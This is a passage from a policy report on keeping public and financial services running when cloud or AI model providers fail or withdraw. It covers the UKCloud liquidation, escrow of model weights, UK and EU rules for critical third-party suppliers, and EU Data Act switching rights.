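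UKCloud's only business was renting computing power and storage to the public sector. *Cabinet Office warned of ‘serious risk’ to services* (Trendall, 2022) reports that the Ministry of Defence, the Met Office and the Cabinet Office had signed contracts with it in the two years before it failed. NHS trusts, police forces and local councils also relied on it, some through software companies that ran their products on its machines. In the year to March 2020, UKCloud lost £16.5 million on revenue of £38.2 million.

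Customers had some warning. Computer Weekly reported that more than a year before UKCloud collapsed, the company had disclosed that it needed £30 million. It also reported that the Cabinet Office began telling customers in early October 2022 to prepare to move.

On 25 October a court put UKCloud into liquidation and appointed the official receiver, a civil servant who winds up failed companies. Two managers from the accountancy firm EY helped run the business. A liquidator usually sells a company's assets to pay its creditors, and so has little scope to keep running a loss-making cloud service for hospitals. According to Hansard's *Written Statements* (2022), the Cabinet Office therefore promised to cover the receiver's costs and to indemnify him against claims over his work. It also provided £20 million in working capital.

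The managers at first told customers that service would continue as usual on existing terms. About a week into November, they raised hosting charges to roughly seven times the contract price, backdated to the start of the month, and warned that they could not guarantee critical services to anyone who didn't pay. Trendall attributes the increase to a legal requirement that the liquidator not run the company at a loss. A firm that had been paying £50,000 a month now owed more than £350,000 a month, so taking three months to move to another provider would cost it at least £900,000 extra.

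Before UKCloud collapsed, one supplier of NHS software had studied moving away from it and concluded that it should realistically allow three months, but the government expected to fund UKCloud for about six weeks. An executive quoted in Computing's *NHS supplier on UKCloud complains of 700% price increase* said that the company could neither absorb the higher charges nor pass them on, and feared that the service would stop before the company had finished moving.

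According to the official notice, *Virtual Infrastructure Group Limited and UKCloud Limited*, UKCloud's services had ended and its customers had moved to other suppliers by 22 February 2023, 120 days after the court order. In *Contingent Liabilities* that May, the Cabinet Office minister Quin (2023) reported "no unexpected disruptions to public services".

The word "unexpected" does not rule out planned interruptions, and Quin was not describing what happened to the companies that received the higher bills. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Government's relationship with digital technology suppliers* (2025), the government's chief commercial officer recalled "real challenges and business continuity issues" after a local cloud provider went bust. He did not name the provider, but it was almost certainly UKCloud. Departments had used it to depend less on the largest cloud companies, and he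 said they now had little choice but to use those companies.

The Cabinet Office had estimated that the liquidation might cost it up to £40 million. By April 2024 it had recovered £2.5 million of the £20 million it provided, and there were no known claims under the indemnity, according to PublicTechnology's *UKCloud collapse has cost Cabinet Office £17.5m so far* (2024). The £20 million was more than half of UKCloud's annual revenue and paid for at most four months of service. When an oil refinery failed in 2025, the government again indemnified the official receiver and provided money for running costs (Parallel Parliament's *Prax Lindsey Oil Refinery* (2025)).

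Officials had also struggled to find out who depended on UKCloud. The National Audit Office's *Lessons learned* (2023) found that no single department fully understood the government's exposure before the company got into trouble. Sir Gareth Rhys Williams, then the government's chief commercial officer, said in the Public Accounts Committee's *Lessons for government* (2024) that UKCloud was "four tiers down" in the supply chain. For critical contracts, the government asks suppliers for plans showing what would happen if they failed, but it traces subcontractors only a couple of tiers down. He thought a database of every subcontractor would cost too much because officials would have to update it daily across 10,000 contracts.

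AI supply chains can have just as many layers. A hospital may buy diagnostic software from a company that reaches a model through a cloud platform, so the model's developer may not know that the hospital uses its model. A regulator that asks developers for a list of their customers would miss the hospital. It would find more of the dependent users, and cover fewer contracts, if it asked hospitals which services they could not do without and required their suppliers to name the underlying model.

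### The continuity-funding gap

Cyxtera, an American data-centre operator, kept running without public money. It entered bankruptcy in June 2023 under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep trading while it restructures its debts under court supervision. Some of its existing lenders committed up to $200 million, subject to the court's approval. They were protecting their investment, since a data centre with paying customers is worth far more than an empty one. Cyxtera reported that its platform operated without interruption, and Brookfield, an infrastructure investor, later bought most of the business for $775 million. UKCloud's liquidators had also hoped to find a buyer, but its service ended without one.

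Builder.ai's lender, Viola Credit, took about $37 million from the company's accounts in 2025, leaving about $5 million. Little is publicly known about what happened to customers' unfinished projects.

Claudia Koon, an independent researcher writing in Internet Policy Review, calls the problem common to such cases the "continuity-funding gap". This is the difference between the money a service in financial distress needs to keep going, move elsewhere or close safely, and the money that someone can lawfully spend on it in time.

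A company with plenty of money can still have a large gap. Suppose an AI provider has $30 million in the bank and needs $12 million to serve its customers for the 60 days they need to move, or $200,000 a day. If a lender has a legal claim to $28 million of the cash, only $2 million is usable and the gap is $10 million. A $10 million government loan would cover the gap, but the usable money runs out after ten days. If the loan takes three weeks to arrange, customers go 11 days without the service.

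The contracts that finance AI infrastructure mostly protect investors. Koon gives the example of a data-centre campus in Louisiana, for which a separate company borrowed $27.3 billion. Meta leases the site and has agreed, under certain conditions, to make a capped payment if the leases end and the property has lost too much value. These terms help determine how much investors get back, but they do not establish whether a service running there could continue or move.

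A regulator could narrow the gap by requiring providers of critical services to set aside cash that lenders cannot claim. But money alone would not be enough. UKCloud's customers could take their software and data to another host. An AI provider's customers can rent servers from many companies, but they also need the provider's model, which escrow could supply.

### From source code to hosted software

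Software escrow began with programs that customers run on their own computers. The customer has a working copy but not the source code, the version that programmers can read and change. The supplier deposits the source code with an escrow agent, and a contract between all three lets the agent release it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program. The customer's copy still works when the supplier fails, so there is usually time to find programmers and for them to learn the code.

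Hosted software runs on computers that the supplier owns or rents, so it may stop as soon as the supplier can't pay its cloud bill. Escrow agents such as Escode and Escrow London have therefore extended their deposits to include what someone would need to take over or rebuild the running system, including database copies, server setup instructions and access to the supplier's cloud account. Some agents now advertise deposits for AI models.

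A useful deposit for a large AI model would contain:

- the weights of each version that dependent users rely on, with the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the tokens a model reads;
- the serving code, which spreads requests across many chips, and a record of the exact chips and supporting software it needs;
- the safety filters, which are often separate models that check requests and answers, along with the standing instructions that the provider gives the main model;
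- customers' fine-tuned versions, which they have trained further on their own examples;
- a set of test questions with the answers the live service gave, so that a new operator can check that the copy behaves the same way;
- written instructions that engineers from outside the company can follow.

Fine-tuned versions need particular care. Many are small files that work only with the exact model they were trained on, so depositing a slightly newer base model could make them useless. They may also reveal confidential material from a customer's records, so the agent must keep each customer's files separate. Customers with fine-tuned versions have the most to gain from escrow, since Kim found that they had to rewrite the most code when they moved.

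AI developers have promised to preserve old models, but these promises are not escrow. When OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, Altman wrote that the company would keep its weights on a special hard drive for future historians. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. These promises guard against deletion but don't give customers the right to use the weights. Anthropic's minimum period would also end when the company did, which is when customers would need an insolvency deposit. The escrow duty that New Consensus proposes is meant for that situation.

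### What it would cost to run the copy

A model with one trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) fills one terabyte if each takes up one byte. Many home computers have a disk that large. Keeping a terabyte in ordinary cloud storage costs about $25 a month, but running the model costs far more.

Suppose 500,000 people depend on the model and each uses 20,000 tokens a day, including both input and output. That is 10 billion tokens a day, or about 116,000 a second. If one server, a machine with several AI chips, can process 10,000 tokens a second, the average load needs 12 servers. Demand varies over the day, however, and if its peak is three times the average, the service needs 35 servers.

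| Dependent users | Tokens per second per server | Servers for the average load | Servers for a threefold peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 10,000 | 12 | 35 |
| 500,000 | 2,000 | 58 | 174 |
| 50,000 | 10,000 | 2 | 4 |

The speed of each server depends heavily on how well engineers have tuned the serving code. A new operator that had the weights but only basic software might get a fifth of the speed and need 174 servers at the peak. A deposit that left out the provider's serving code could make the service five times as expensive to run, even if it included everything else. The operator would also need spare servers to cover breakdowns.

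If a server costs $50 an hour, again an invented figure, 35 of them cost about $7.6 million for 180 days. Twenty engineers and support staff at $25,000 a month each would add $3 million. The total of $10.6 million comes to about $3.50 a month for each user, which hospitals and banks could easily pay. But the operator would have to pay for servers and staff before it collected the first fees, so even if the users had a perfect copy of the model, the operator would need cash in advance to run it.

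The operator must also be able to get the servers quickly. Keeping 35 of them idle all year would cost $15.3 million, and a permanent team of 20 would cost another $6 million. The total of $21.3 million is nearly the $22.5 million a year that a fallback was worth in the earlier hypothetical example. The operator could spend less by contracting for the right to take over machines that normally do less urgent work, such as university research. Limiting the service to people who could not wait would help even more. With 50,000 users, four servers would be enough, though the operator might still need most of the staff.

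### Who may use the deposit, and when

Insolvency is the obvious reason to release a deposit, but it is a poor trigger on its own. UKCloud kept serving customers after the court order, so an automatic release that day would have been unnecessary, while a solvent provider can stop its service without any court being involved. A better agreement would allow release in any of these cases:

- the provider becomes insolvent and nobody with enough money promises within a day to keep the service running;
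- the service stays down for longer than an agreed period, such as 48 hours;
- the provider cuts off dependent users before a required notice period ends.

A provider has little reason to accept the last of these terms voluntarily, because doing so would weaken any threat to withdraw. The government would probably have to require the term by law or make it a condition of selling to public bodies. It would also have to compensate the provider, as with a temporary takeover.

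An ordinary escrow agreement may let the supplier object to a release and send the matter to arbitration. A customer with a working copy of the software can wait for the outcome, but users of a hosted model may have only hours. An escrow agreement for a hosted model could let an emergency operator start at once and set aside part of the fees for the provider, while an independent expert decides within days whether the release was justified.

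The customer needs a right to use the model before the provider gets into trouble. Under section 365(n) of the US Bankruptcy Code, a licensee of intellectual property can keep using it if the bankrupt owner rejects the contract, and the protection covers a linked escrow agreement. But an AI customer normally buys access to a service and may have no licence to the weights, so the contract should grant a limited licence from the start, which the customer can use only after the weights are released from escrow. Lenders with a claim on the provider's intellectual property should agree to this when they make the loan, or they may try to stop the release later.

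Another government could also prevent the release. If the provider is American, the US government could use export controls to forbid it, as it did with access to Fable 5. Even if an escrow agent in London held a copy, using it against such an order could expose the agent, the cloud company and the customers to US penalties. Escrow is therefore better protection against insolvency or a commercial withdrawal than against a shutdown ordered by a foreign government.

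The internet's address system has an arrangement that covers most of these needs. ICANN, which coordinates domain names, has arranged for emergency operators to take over if a company that runs one of the newer address endings can no longer perform its basic functions. It requires these companies to deposit their registration records with an escrow agent and to secure funding for a takeover in advance. It first used the system in 2017, when the British registry Nominet took over the ending .wed. An emergency operator for an AI model would have a harder job, because registration records follow a standard format that any competent registry can use, while each developer's model and serving code are different.

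### Testing a secret

An untested deposit may be worthless. An agent can easily check that the files are present, complete and free of corruption. A better test is to have engineers who have never worked for the provider restore the service using only the deposit, then ask it the stored test questions and compare the answers. Some answers will differ in wording because many AI models choose words partly at random, so the testers need to decide beforehand how much difference to accept. They should repeat the test whenever the provider moves dependent users to a new version, or the deposit will gradually stop matching the service it is supposed to replace.

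Testing a deposit creates an opportunity for theft, because a full test requires decrypting the weights and loading them onto working servers. The weights of a leading model may have cost billions of dollars to develop, and a thief with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy a terabyte in about 13 minutes. Offline storage and encryption protect the deposit while it is not in use. The agent can also split the decryption key among five people or organisations so that any three can unlock the files together. No single insider could then steal the stored model, and the provider could not block a release by withholding its part of the key.

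The escrow agent could give the weights to one emergency operator with a secure data centre instead of to every customer. Hospitals could then send requests to the operator over the internet, as they did with the provider before. This would leave one copy to guard instead of hundreds, and the operator could delete it when the agreed period ends. The operator's reliability would become critical, so a regulator would have to approve the operator in advance.

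### The safety objection to releasing a model

A live AI service depends on its developer to watch for suspicious patterns across many accounts, ban abusive users and repair safeguards when someone finds a way around them, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A copy in escrow would include the safety filters as of the last deposit, but not the people who improve them. Attackers would have months to look for weaknesses in a system that might never be updated.

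An emergency operator could reduce this risk by serving only known institutions, logging how they use the model and turning off functions they do not need. A hospital that uses a model to summarise medical notes does not need it to write or run code. The operator could also keep a small team to fix urgent faults, though outsiders would probably be slower than the original developers. These restrictions would be much harder to apply to a consumer chatbot with millions of anonymous users, so escrow is less suitable for that kind of service.

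The agreement should not allow the release of a model that a regulator has judged dangerous and stopped, and the deposit should include an older version to release instead. The agreement could also leave the developer's most capable models out of escrow, because a stolen model with strong cyberattack abilities could do more harm than the loss of the service.

For some users, a model with openly published weights would make escrow unnecessary. Anyone can store a copy in advance, test it and, if the licence permits, run it without asking the developer. The model still needs servers and staff, and the user or operator must provide safeguards. Its main disadvantage as a fallback is that a hospital would have to validate it for each important task. If the hospital can do that in advance, it may have little use for an expensive escrow arrangement. Escrow is most valuable where validation takes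 many months or where users have built customised versions that they cannot easily recreate.

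## Supervision of critical technology suppliers to banks in the UK and EU

The British government struggled to find out who depended on UKCloud, and financial authorities in the UK and the EU want to avoid the same problem. They now directly supervise certain technology suppliers, known as critical third parties, that many financial firms depend on.

### Why supervising the banks was not enough

Supervisors have long made each bank responsible for checking its own suppliers, managing the risk and planning for the loss of a service. But each bank sees only its own contracts. If 30 banks choose the same reliable cloud company, each choice may be sensible, yet one fault could stop all 30 at once. Few banks are important enough customers to make Amazon or Microsoft change how they run their systems.

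The Bank of England's supervisory statement *Operational resilience* (SS6/24, 2024) explains how such a fault could spread. If the fault stops some banks from sending payments, others that were counting on the money may run short of cash the same day. Customers may then lose confidence even in banks it did not affect. AI adds a further risk, because firms that use the same model may all make the same mistakes if its performance declines. The statement accepts that relying on a few suppliers can sometimes make firms more resilient. This reliance is most dangerous when the service is hard to replace and the firms using it are important to the financial system.

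*UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the Treasury's finding that more than 65% of UK organisations relied on the same four companies for their computing infrastructure. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) warned that advances in AI were increasing cyber and operational risks and deepening links across the financial system through shared technologies and providers.

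### How the UK regime works

The Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party on the regulators' recommendation, but only if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) then jointly oversee the supplier's services to financial firms, but not its other services. Most of the demanding rules apply only to "systemic" services, those whose failure could threaten that stability or confidence.

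The first four designations, which took effect on 13 July 2026, cover Amazon Web Services EMEA, Google Cloud EMEA, Microsoft Ireland Operations and Oracle Corporation UK. On 17 November the Treasury announced five more: BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3. The law sets no maximum number, but the government expects the total to remain small (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

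A designated supplier must map everything its systemic services rely on, report serious incidents and work with banks and regulators when one happens. It has three months to submit a first assessment of its own compliance, so the first four suppliers' assessments were due by mid-October 2026. Within a year it should also run its first scenario tests, which assume that something has already gone wrong and check whether the supplier can keep the disruption within a tolerable limit.

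The suggested scenarios include cyberattacks, power cuts, missing staff and the failure of an essential subcontractor, but not a supplier's decision to withdraw or a foreign government's order to stop. However, the regulators can ask for particular tests, and they consider a scenario plausible if it is consistent with past events. After the shutdown of Fable 5 in June 2026, they could reasonably ask a cloud company to test what would happen to banks if a leading AI model became unavailable in an evening.

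### The rule on ending a service

Requirement 8 in the Bank of England's statement is the regime's most relevant rule on a supplier's departure. It requires a critical third party to prepare for the end of any systemic service "for any reason". Possible reasons include a takeover, insolvency, sanctions and enforcement action, so the supplier must plan even for a stoppage that the regulators cause.

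The supplier needs arrangements to end the service in an orderly way and, where applicable, transfer it to another company or to the bank. It must also be able to return the bank's data and other assets in an easily accessible format. The regulators expect it to share its termination plans with banks so that the banks can write their own, and to support them for an "appropriate transitional period" after the service ends. Its yearly assessment should include evidence that it could keep the service running during the handover.

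Requirement 8 does not say how many days' notice the supplier must give, whereas American health insurers must give their customers 180 days. A supplier and a regulator could therefore disagree about how much notice is appropriate at the time when banks need to know.

The statement also protects the supplier's intellectual property by not requiring it to transfer its technology or let others use it "beyond what is necessary to enable an orderly termination and transition". This limit may hardly matter to a bank leaving an ordinary cloud company, which can run its own software elsewhere, but a bank losing an AI service needs the model itself. The statement does not settle whether an orderly transition requires temporary use of a copy, as the bank could argue, or only a few more months of service from the supplier's own computers, as the supplier could reply.

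Requirement 8 still applies if the supplier becomes insolvent, though the person handling the insolvency can ask for an exemption. An insolvent supplier would also need money, as UKCloud did, to keep its service running while banks moved elsewhere.

### What the EU requires of banks and suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires a bank to have a documented exit plan for any technology service that supports a critical or important function. The bank must test the plan sufficiently and review it periodically. The plan must identify alternatives and explain how the bank would move its work and data without disrupting its business.

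The contract for such a service must also provide for an adequate transition period, during which the supplier keeps serving the bank while the bank switches to a replacement. This applies whether or not the EU has designated the supplier as critical. For example, a French bank that buys a model directly from OpenAI and uses it to approve loans needs this clause in its contract. British banks must also plan for suddenly losing a supplier, but Requirement 8 places duties on the supplier only after the Treasury designates it.

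DORA allows weak tests. A bank could have its managers spend an afternoon discussing what they would do without their AI supplier, or it could run a day's real work on a second model. Only the trial with real work would give the bank a realistic idea of how long switching would take.

The EU's three financial supervisory authorities designate critical suppliers, and one of them leads the oversight of each. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses, Oracle, IBM, SAP, Bloomberg and Deutsche Telekom. A designated supplier from outside the EU must set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months, or EU financial firms may no longer use it. The UK does not require a subsidiary, but asks for a central point of contact and a British address where regulators can send legal documents.

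### AI models that banks reach through a cloud

Neither the nine British designations nor the first EU list includes OpenAI, Anthropic or any other company whose main business is developing AI models. Google comes closest, because its cloud company belongs to the group that develops the Gemini models. British regulators can demand information from other companies in a designated supplier's group, so they could question Google's model developers directly.

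Amazon and Microsoft also sell access to models from independent developers. If the regulators treat such a service as systemic, the developer may count as a "Key Nth Party Provider", a company in the supply chain that is essential to the service. The cloud company must then manage the risk of losing the developer and test the effects of that loss, but the developer does not have to give banks a termination plan.

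*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains why supervising only one company in the chain leaves gaps. The developer knows its model's weaknesses but not how a bank will use it, and the bank may never learn of those weaknesses. The paper argues that regulation should recognise each company's contribution to the risk, while the bank remains primarily responsible. Microsoft helped fund the research and has an interest in how regulators divide that responsibility.

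A designated cloud company could still protect banks if an AI developer withdraws. It may already run the model on its own servers, and its contract with the developer would then determine whether it can continue. Regulators could press it to negotiate the right to serve banks for, say, six months after the developer withdraws. This would work somewhat like escrow, except that the cloud company would already be running the model and its engineers would know how to operate it. The arrangement would not help a bank that buys directly from the developer, and a US export-control order could override it.

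### How much British finance relies on outside AI

The most recent evidence is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a voluntary survey conducted with the FCA. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded, including banks, insurers and investment firms, and that 105 completed the full questionnaire. According to Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), the survey covered everything from machine learning to generative AI and agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The 86% of firms that reported using AI may therefore include some whose only AI is an old fraud-detection model. The figure was 75% in 2024, but the regulators warn that the respondents and scope have changed since then.

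Outside suppliers provided 39% of all AI systems that firms reported and 53% of those rated as highly material, up from 35% in 2024. These percentages count systems, so a few large firms strongly influence them. Ten firms accounted for 43% of all systems (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*).

The share of systems that were highly material fell from 16% to about 7%, but their number rose. If the two surveys are comparable, the number of highly material systems from outside suppliers must have grown by about half or more. Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of AI from outside suppliers, compared with 77% for AI they had built themselves, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts.

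The three largest suppliers accounted for 79% of cloud and computing relationships. Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024) reports that in the 2024 survey, the top three had 73% of the cloud market but only 44% of the model market. These figures support the regulators' decision to start with cloud companies.

Most firms did not yet let AI agents make their most sensitive decisions. Of those that completed the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed agents, but only 2% had agents that could start and finish tasks with little human involvement. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year to make trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. Losing an agent would probably slow most firms' staff without stopping payments, though banks also use other kinds of AI in payments.

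### Shelby's ranking of AI dependencies

A bank needs to know which of its AI systems would cause serious trouble if they disappeared. Shelby sorts AI systems into four tiers using two measures, dependency and criticality. Dependency has three classes and measures how easily a firm could do without the system. Criticality measures how much an important service relies on it.

| Tier | Criticality | If the bank lost the AI | What the bank should do |
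|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | It has no workable alternative | Plan for exit, seek assurance from the provider, inform the board and try to create an alternative |
| 2 | High | Another model or a simpler process could take over | Rehearse the change regularly |
| 3 | Low | It has no workable alternative | Watch for any increase in criticality |
| 4 | Low | Another model could take over | Apply ordinary monitoring |

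In one of Shelby's examples, a bank replaces its rule-based software for monitoring transactions with an AI model. The bank first lists every AI component in its payments service, including any hidden inside products it has bought. It rates the monitoring model as highly critical because payments depend on it. If the bank has scrapped the old software and has no other way to monitor transactions, the model belongs in Tier 1.

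The bank then sets a limit on how much disruption it can tolerate. British rules already require such a limit for each important service, usually expressed as a length of time. But an AI model may answer every request on time while missing more and more suspicious payments, so Shelby recommends setting a limit on errors too. For example, the bank could test the model each week on 1,000 payments known to be suspicious and treat it as having failed if it caught fewer than 900.

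Finally, the bank needs a fallback. It could keep a version of the old rules up to date and practise switching to it, which would move the model to Tier 2. This costs money every year, and the bank sees no benefit until the model fails. The ranking at least forces managers either to pay for a fallback or to accept the risk openly.

The bank should also assess how much it depends on each provider across all the services it uses. In another of Shelby's examples, one AI company supports a customer-service assistant, several office tools and the checking of new customers' documents. The bank might manage without any one of these for a week, but it would lose all of them at once if the company withdrew.

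The method relies on judgement, so two banks could put the same model in different tiers. Shelby suggests developing a score based on the time and effort needed to replace a system. But even an accurate score for each bank could mislead a regulator. Suppose three AI companies each serve 100 banks and have room for 20 more. Any one bank can switch easily, so all 300 put their models in Tier 2. If one company leaves, 100 banks need a new supplier and the other two have room for only 40. Regulators can see this problem only by combining the banks' plans and asking suppliers about their spare capacity.

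### A punishment that cuts off the service

The strongest sanction in both regimes is to end a supplier's service to financial firms. British regulators can order the supplier to stop providing the service, while national authorities in the EU can order banks to stop using it.

| Purpose | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Get information | Question the supplier and its group, or have an expert review it | Request documents, investigate and inspect |
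| Change what the supplier does | Give a binding direction | Make a recommendation, which the supplier can reject with reasons |
| Use publicity | Publicly censure the supplier | Disclose that the supplier gave no adequate response |
| Impose a financial penalty | No power to fine | Charge up to 1% of average daily worldwide turnover for each day of non-compliance, for up to six months |
| Restrict or end the service | Set conditions, or ban the supplier from serving financial firms | Order banks to suspend or end their use of the service |

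Under the EU's penalty, a supplier with €100 billion in annual turnover could pay about €2.7 million a day, or roughly €500 million over six months, which is 0.5% of its annual turnover. The penalty applies only if the supplier withholds information, obstructs an investigation or fails to report on what it has done about a recommendation, so the supplier can reject the recommendation itself without paying anything.

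A complete ban would cause the disruption that both regimes were meant to prevent. In the earlier hypothetical example, the provider made $100 million a year in the country, and losing its service for 120 days caused $600 million of harm. A regulator that banned this provider overnight would hurt the public far more than the provider. The provider would know this and could reasonably doubt that the regulator would ever impose a ban.

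DORA deals with part of this problem. Before ordering banks to stop using a supplier, an authority must consider whether the order would endanger their business. It must also give them time to carry out their exit plans. Good exit plans therefore make the sanction more credible, because the authority can use it without interrupting the banks' operations.

A British regulator could also ban new contracts and renewals but let existing contracts run. Suppose a supplier earns £200 million a year from British banks on three-year contracts that expire at an even rate. It would lose about £33 million in the first year, £100 million in the second and £167 million in the third. The supplier would have a growing reason to comply, and most banks would have many months to find a replacement. A bank whose contract expired a week after the ban began would need an extension.

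For most safety problems, a binding direction is a better tool than a ban. Regulators could order a cloud company to repair a fault, restrict a dangerous feature or stop moving banks to an untested model, and the rest of the service could continue. EU authorities can only recommend such changes to the supplier, so they may have to choose between a recommendation it can reject and an order that disrupts the banks.

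### A supplier that wants to leave

A ban on serving British banks does not punish a supplier that wants to stop serving them. Requirement 8 would still oblige the supplier to leave in an orderly way, and the regulators could direct it to continue its service during the handover. If the supplier refused, they would probably need to go to court.

Three of the first four companies the Treasury designated are registered in Ireland or Luxembourg, but their groups have data centres and many other customers in Britain, so they would have a lot to lose by defying a court. An AI developer that served British banks from computers in Virginia might have nothing in the country except some sales staff and an address for receiving legal documents. Designating it would give regulators information and a termination plan, but not a working copy of its model.

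The EU is better prepared for a commercial withdrawal because each bank's contract must include a transition period. The bank can sue a supplier that leaves early. If a designated supplier is based outside the EU, the subsidiary requirement gives the bank a company within the EU to pursue. But damages could come years later and would not help the bank process loan applications in the meantime. The EU subsidiary may also depend on its parent's technology, as SVB UK did.

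Neither the UK nor the EU regime lets an authority take over a supplier and run its service, as it could with a failing bank. At most, the regimes could delay a withdrawal, and the value of that delay would depend on whether banks used it to switch suppliers.

These protections also cover only the financial sector. A bank may have a tested exit plan and a copy of its cloud company's termination plan, while a hospital that uses the same model through the same cloud has neither. The EU's Data Act does give cloud customers in every sector some rights to switch providers.

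## The EU Data Act's rules on switching provider

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives cloud customers a right to leave their provider and take their data. This works well for data, but an AI user who switches also has to replace a model, and the Act does little to make that easier.

### What the Act requires

Articles 23 to 31 of the Data Act (EUR-Lex) cover "data processing services", roughly what most people call cloud computing. These include rented servers and storage (infrastructure), platforms on which customers build software, and finished software that runs online. The rules apply to any provider with customers in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. A customer may move to another provider's service of the same type or to its own computers.

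The customer starts by giving the provider notice, which the contract can set at no more than two months. A transition period of up to 30 days follows, during which the provider must help with the move, keep the service running and warn of known risks of interruption. If 30 days is technically unfeasible, the provider has 14 working days from the request to explain why and propose a longer period of up to seven months. The customer can also extend the transition once, for as long as it thinks appropriate. After the transition ends, the customer has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data.

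The customer can take its "exportable data", which covers its inputs, the service's outputs and the metadata generated by its use. It can also take "digital assets", such as applications, settings and access rights, if it has a right to use them independently of the contract it is leaving. The provider can withhold its own trade secrets and intellectual property, and data that would expose security weaknesses.

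Providers of infrastructure, such as rented servers, must take reasonable steps to help the customer reach "functional equivalence", which means the new service gives a materially comparable result for the same input. Someone replacing an AI model wants almost exactly this, but the duty applies only to infrastructure. Providers of platforms and software must offer open interfaces and export data in a common machine-readable format. They must also follow EU technical standards once these exist, and the European Commission's *Results of the study on interoperability of data processing services* (2026) was preparation for the first batch. The Commission's *FAQ Data Act* (2026) concludes that no provider has to help a customer rebuild its service at the new supplier.

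Since January 2024, providers have had to limit switching charges to their own costs. From 12 January 2027, they can't charge for switching at all, including for transferring the data out. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *EU cloud switching fees end in January* that customers will still pay ordinary service fees and their own migration costs. A customer that uses two providers at once may also have to pay the cost of ongoing data transfers between them.

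Transfer charges are small for AI services that handle text. A token of English text is about four bytes, so the 500,000 users in the earlier escrow example would produce about 15 terabytes a year. Moving that much data would cost about $1,500 at an assumed price of 10 cents a gigabyte.

### Is access to an AI model a covered service?

Under the Act, a data processing service must let customers use shared computing resources over a network whenever they need them. The resources must be "configurable, scalable and elastic", and customers must be able to obtain them quickly and with little help. The Commission contrasts this with music streaming, where customers want to hear songs rather than buy computing.

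The Maltese lawyer Gauci argues in *The EU Data Act and Generative AI* that a model's API usually counts as a cloud service, because a business that signs up online, pays by the token and can increase its use at will is in substance buying computing power. The Act's introductory text supports this reading, since it counts software and applications as computing resources. Gauci thinks the case is even clearer for models sold through a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock.

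Guidance from national regulators gives some support to the argument that an AI model service is not a "data processing service" under the Act. *Cloud providers lose switching fees in January 2027, ACM guidance says* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft guidance from ACM, the Dutch consumer and competition authority. ACM thinks the customer must be using the service specifically for its access to shared computing capacity, though it would interpret doubtful parts of the definition broadly. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, on its page *data processing service*, excludes services where the customer uses only a function that data processing makes possible. An AI developer could argue that its service falls outside the definition because a bank buys answers from a particular model and never configures a server.

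The law firm Heuking (2026) raises the same doubt about online accounting programs, whose users set payroll rules but do not manage computers. France Digitale, a start-up lobby group, wants the Act to exclude software companies that operate independently of cloud infrastructure providers (*Data Act What impact on European SaaS startups and scaleups*, 2025).

Gauci has the better argument on business APIs, because customers build their own software on them and scale their use up and down much as they would with rented servers. A consumer chatbot is closer to music streaming and is probably not covered by the switching rules. Business versions that let a customer manage staff accounts, data retention and customised models are harder to classify. The regulators' guidance does not bind the courts, and the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide.

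A hospital can write the same rights into its contract without waiting for that decision. The European Commission's *Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms on data access and use* includes standard clauses on switching, termination and business continuity for cloud contracts. A small hospital may struggle to get a large AI company to accept these clauses.

### What a customer can take, and what it cannot

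If the Act covers an AI service, its rules probably apply to the parts of that service as follows.

| Part of the service | Can the customer take it? | What happens at the new provider |
|---|---|---|
| Chat history | Yes | The new model can read it but may respond differently |
| Documents | Yes | The customer must load them and rebuild any search index |
| Prompts | Yes | Some may need rewriting |
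| Training examples | Yes | The customer can use them to train another model, at a cost |
| Tool connections | Its own code and settings, but not the provider's software | The customer must reconnect each tool and check its permissions |
| Fine-tuned weights | Probably not | They would not work without the original model |
| The model's behaviour | No | The new model makes different mistakes |
| Tests passed with the old model | The questions and results | The questions remain useful, but the results say nothing about the new model |

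Gauci finds no way for a customer to obtain model weights under the Act. A customer that had a model fine-tuned on its own records might argue that the resulting version is partly its own product. The provider could reply that handing over the weights would reveal trade secrets, which article 30 exempts it from disclosing. Gauci also treats model outputs as outside the Act, but this is less convincing, because the passage he cites concerns data from connected products such as cars, and the switching rules expressly include output data.

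Internet Policy Review notes that exporting data from a proprietary AI service may not preserve what the model did with it. Article 29 partly deals with this by requiring providers, where relevant, to tell customers which services are very complex or costly to switch, or impossible to switch without significant interference. A company that sells fine-tuning should therefore warn customers, before they sign, that they cannot take the tuned model with them if they switch.

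Forum Standaardisatie's *Onderzoek cloud portabiliteit* (2026), a Dutch report on standards, calls switching cloud services complex, costly and often barely feasible. WIK-Consult's *Classification of Data Processing Services for the Purposes of Switching Providers* examined 2,964 services from 19 cloud companies for the German regulator and confidently assigned 2,536 of them to a service type, so finding a service of "the same type" is usually possible. But cloud companies and customers told the researchers that moving a single service while keeping the rest is harder for platforms, and especially for software, than for infrastructure. Software is less standardised, and customers have configured it to suit themselves. A hospital that reaches an AI model through its main cloud supplier would face this problem if it wanted to replace only the model.

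### A bank moves one workflow

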